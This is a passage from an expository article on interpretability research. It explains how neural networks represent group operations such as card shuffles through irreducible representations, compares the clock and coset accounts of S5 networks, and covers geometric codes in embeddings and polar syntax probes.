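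A range of whole numbers also has two ends, so a slow wave across a model's number representations is not necessarily part of a circle. This theory doesn't explain the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, because it predicts that amplitude falls steadily as frequency increases.

### Operations that depend on order

Modular addition gives the same result in either order, but the result of two card shuffles can depend on which comes first. If three cards start in the order ABC, swapping the first two and then moving the last card to the front gives CBA. Doing the steps in the opposite order gives ACB.

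Giving each shuffle a single complex number can't capture this dependence on order. If multiplying the numbers corresponded to performing the shuffles in turn, CBA and ACB would have the same number, because zw = wz. For five cards, there are only two consistent ways to assign the numbers. One assigns 1 to every shuffle. The other assigns 1 to shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest, so the only phases are 0° and 180°.

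Matrices can represent order because their product can depend on the order of multiplication. If the three cards are at the corners of a triangle centred on (0, 0), a rotation by 120° moves all three, and the flip from (x, y) to (x, −y) swaps two. Flipping and then rotating mirrors the triangle in a line at 60°, while rotating and then flipping mirrors it in a line at −60°.

A group is a collection of operations that contains the combination of any two members, an operation that does nothing, and an inverse for every member. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each member so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). It is irreducible unless all the matrices map the same smaller, nonzero subspace into itself, such as a line within the plane they act on.

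The group S₅ consists of all the shuffles of five cards. Each shuffle rearranges a list of five numbers, which gives a 5 × 5 matrix. These matrices form a reducible representation, because they all leave a list of five equal numbers unchanged. Removing that direction leaves the standard representation, which has four dimensions and is irreducible. S₅ has seven irreducible representations, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6.

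The Fourier transform then works as before, with matrices in place of complex exponentials. For a list of weights w(g) over the N members of a group, the coefficient for ρ is

F = (1/N) Σ w(g) ρ(g⁻¹)

For modular addition, ρ(n) = e^{iωn} and F is one complex number, whose angle is the phase. For the standard representation of S₅, F is a 4 × 4 matrix. The squares of the dimensions of S₅'s seven irreducible representations add up to 120, so the transform still turns 120 weights into 120 numbers.

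### The amplitude and phase of a matrix

A matrix has a counterpart to r e^{iφ}. Any square matrix M factors as

M = UP

where P stretches or shrinks along perpendicular directions, and U rotates or reflects without changing any length. This is the polar decomposition. For a 1 × 1 matrix, P is the amplitude r and U is e^{iφ}. For a larger example, let M take (x, y) to (−2y, x). P doubles y, and U is then a quarter turn. The amplitude has become two stretch factors, 1 and 2, while the phase is still a single angle of 90°.

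A rotation in four dimensions takes six angles to describe, so U no longer has a single phase. The product of U₁P₁ and U₂P₂ is also generally not U₁U₂ times P₁P₂, so the rule that amplitudes multiply and angles add no longer holds.

This decomposition is mathematics, not a finding about networks. The closest use of it is inside a proof in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, which factors the coefficients with maps that preserve some lengths and send all other directions to zero. The paper's main theorem concerns squaring neurons trained on every pair of members of a group, starting with very small outputs. Each neuron almost surely settles on one irreducible representation and its complex conjugate. Its three coefficients, F₁ and F₂ for the inputs and F₃ for the output, satisfy

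F₃ = λF₂F₁, with λ > 0

For 1 × 1 matrices, this is the familiar φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. For larger matrices, the theorem also shows that each coefficient has rank one, so its output depends only on the input's component along one direction and always lies along another. The neuron has this pair of directions in place of a phase. A real 4 × 4 matrix of rank one takes seven numbers to specify, compared with 16 for a general 4 × 4 matrix.

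The theorem doesn't establish that the finished network answers correctly, which the paper proves only for commutative groups and supports with experiments for the others. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extends the task to longer sequences and proves that two-layer networks starting from vanishingly small weights learn one irreducible representation at a time. The width such a network needs grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, whereas a recurrent network can combine the elements one by one.

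### Two accounts of the same networks

Before these theorems, researchers had trained ReLU networks on S₅ and disagreed about what the networks learned. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a generalised clock. In their account, the network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each answer c by the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹), the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace is largest when c = ab. For modular addition it equals 2 cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is the clock's score.

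The main network had 128 neurons. Seven used the representation with values 1 and −1, 119 used the standard one, and two were always off. Traces from these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance of the logits. In the standard neurons, ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance, but removing it raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the parts that depended on a or b alone did not change the loss.

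Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same design in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for the 1 and −1. In their account, a typical neuron helps to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the combined shuffle sends card 1 to place 5. The second shuffle sends the card in exactly one place to place 5, so the answer is yes only if the first shuffle sends card 1 to that place.

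The neuron can check this by adding two values. It assigns the five middle places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one shuffle and the opposite values for the other, so the sum is zero exactly when the places match. A ReLU also outputs zero for negative sums, so other neurons have to cover those cases. The answers to 25 such questions, one for each pairing of card and place, identify any shuffle. The 24 shuffles that give a yes to a particular question form a coset, and Stander and colleagues found neurons that were almost constant on the cosets of various subgroups.

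Both accounts fit much of the same data because the questions and the traces are closely related. Count the cards that ab and c send to the same place. This count equals 1 plus the standard trace of ρ(abc⁻¹):

| Candidate answer c | Cards in agreement | Standard trace |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 5 | 4 |
| Right except for one swap | 3 | 2 |
| Every card in the wrong place | 0 | −1 |

A network that only counts agreements will therefore have logits that look like traces, and its Fourier transform will show the standard representation.

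Stander and colleagues also offered evidence that they thought only cosets could explain. Neurons concentrated on the same coset had output weights with an average correlation of 81.4%, compared with about zero for neurons that merely used related subgroups. When they replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. This drop in loss is weaker evidence than it seems, because the modular addition network of He and colleagues also kept perfect accuracy and had a lower loss with the absolute value, for reasons explained by its neurons' phases.

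Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that each account correctly describes individual neurons but doesn't explain how they work together. For the standard representation, they identified five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions that every shuffle of five cards merely rearranges. If b and b′ are two of these vectors and a is a fixed vector, a neuron's weights are, apart from scale,

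b · ρ(x)a for the first input, −a · ρ(y)b′ for the second, and −b · ρ(z)b′ for the answer z

A full set has one neuron for each of the 25 pairs of b and b′. These weights are constant on cosets and come from a single irreducible representation. They also satisfy the later theorem. Their coefficients are F₁ = abᵀ, F₂ = −b′aᵀ and F₃ = −b′bᵀ, so F₂F₁ = |a|²F₃.

To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into proofs of accuracy for 100 networks. The proofs took about a third of the time needed to run every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. For roughly half, they guaranteed nothing. Many of those networks departed visibly from the formula, for example because some of the 25 pairs were missing. Proofs based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network, although Wu and colleagues accept that their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. They also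 repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account can't describe, and the results were in the same direction, so those interventions are weak evidence for cosets.

S₅ has two irreducible representations of dimension four, but the networks of Chughtai and colleagues learned the standard one much more often. Wu and colleagues explain this by the number of neurons each requires. The standard one needs a set of five vectors and hence 25 neurons, while the other needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

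### Word statistics beyond cycles

Matrix-valued waves can also come from data, without training on a group. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the explanation of the month circle to other symmetries. If the members of a group rearrange a set of words without changing their co-occurrence scores, the word embeddings consist of entries of the group's irreducible representations.

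Their musical example uses the 24 major and minor triads (three-note chords) in 371 Bach chorales. Transposition moves every chord by the same number of semitones. Inversion swaps major and minor and reverses the direction of movement, so the order of the two operations matters. Averaging the scores over both operations left 19 distinct values, which explained 82.2% of the variance. Averaging over transposition alone left 26, which explained 83.0%.

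In the strongest plane, the major chord m semitones above C lies at the angle 150° × m + φ, and the minor chord at 150° × m − φ. Moving up a fifth, or seven semitones, changes the angle by 1,050°, which is equivalent to −30°. Neighbouring chords of each type are therefore a fifth apart, forming the circle of fifths. Each chord has an angle, but a change of phase can only rotate the circle. This accounts for transposition, which is half of the symmetry, but not for inversion, which reflects the circle.

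A star's position in the sky takes more than one angle to describe. Earlier researchers had found that language models represent stars and constellations on a sphere, and Storan and colleagues reanalysed Mistral Large 2's activations for 188 of these objects. Each frequency on a circle has two waves, a cosine and a sine, while the corresponding waves on a sphere, called spherical harmonics, come in groups of three, five, seven and so on. The main components of the model's activations followed this order, as did those of four of the six other models. The best three-dimensional view matched the true positions in the sky with an average cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.12 when the researchers shuffled the objects.

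Four observing guides with 131,000 tokens in total gave a weaker match of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. Simulations suggested that 32 to 64 times as much text would close the gap. The theorems apply to word embeddings, so extending them to a language model's activations is an assumption. The comparison also doesn't test whether the model uses the sphere.

### Angles that label categories

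Some researchers use the word "polar" for a code that involves no cycle. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, studied how models represent grammar. In "The cat chases the mouse", "cat" is the subject of "chases" and "mouse" is its object. Their polar probe is a matrix B applied to the difference between the activations of two words, h_i and h_j:

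s = B(h_i − h_j)

The squared length of s estimates how many grammatical links separate the words, so a short s indicates a direct link. The direction of s gives the type of link, such as subject or object. Reversing s swaps the roles of the two words, so s also distinguishes the verb from its subject.

On new sentences, the probe scored 95% at telling whether two links had the same type, where chance is 50%. The raw activations scored 80%, and a polar probe trained on an untrained model scored 50%. In three models, the probe at layer 16 recovered 60.6% to 70.2% of all links with the correct type and direction.

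The angle in this code is not a phase, because it doesn't measure how far something has moved. Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the probe to make links of the same type parallel and links of different types perpendicular, so subject and object links should be 90° apart, and both should be 90° from any third type. On the weekday circle, by contrast, Tuesday is about 51° from Monday and Wednesday about 103°, so the angle is proportional to the number of days between them. Turning a subject link by 90° has no definite result, since every other type lies 90° away in its own direction. Turning it 45° toward an object link gives a direction halfway between the two, which doesn't correspond to any grammatical relation.

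The researchers also set the right angles as a goal rather than discovering them. They found that a single matrix can meet this goal fairly well on sentences outside its training data.

*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to short descriptions of ordered variables, spatial layouts, social interactions, family trees and metro maps. In the middle layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rank correlation between the probe's distances and the true distances reached about 0.80. For relation types, it was about 0.50 to 0.70. Both correlations fell as the descriptions included more people or objects. Adding a relation's direction to an activation also shifted the model's answers. This is evidence that the direction matters, but it doesn't show that the angles between directions matter.

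Spatial layouts are a partial exception to the rule that intermediate angles are meaningless, because a direction halfway between "right of" and "above" could mean diagonally up and to the right. In family trees, as with shuffled cards, order matters, since a mother's father is not a father's mother. If "mother" and "father" were each a fixed arrow, adding them in either order would give the same point, putting both grandparents in the same place. Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore tested whether the code could still hold among close relatives.
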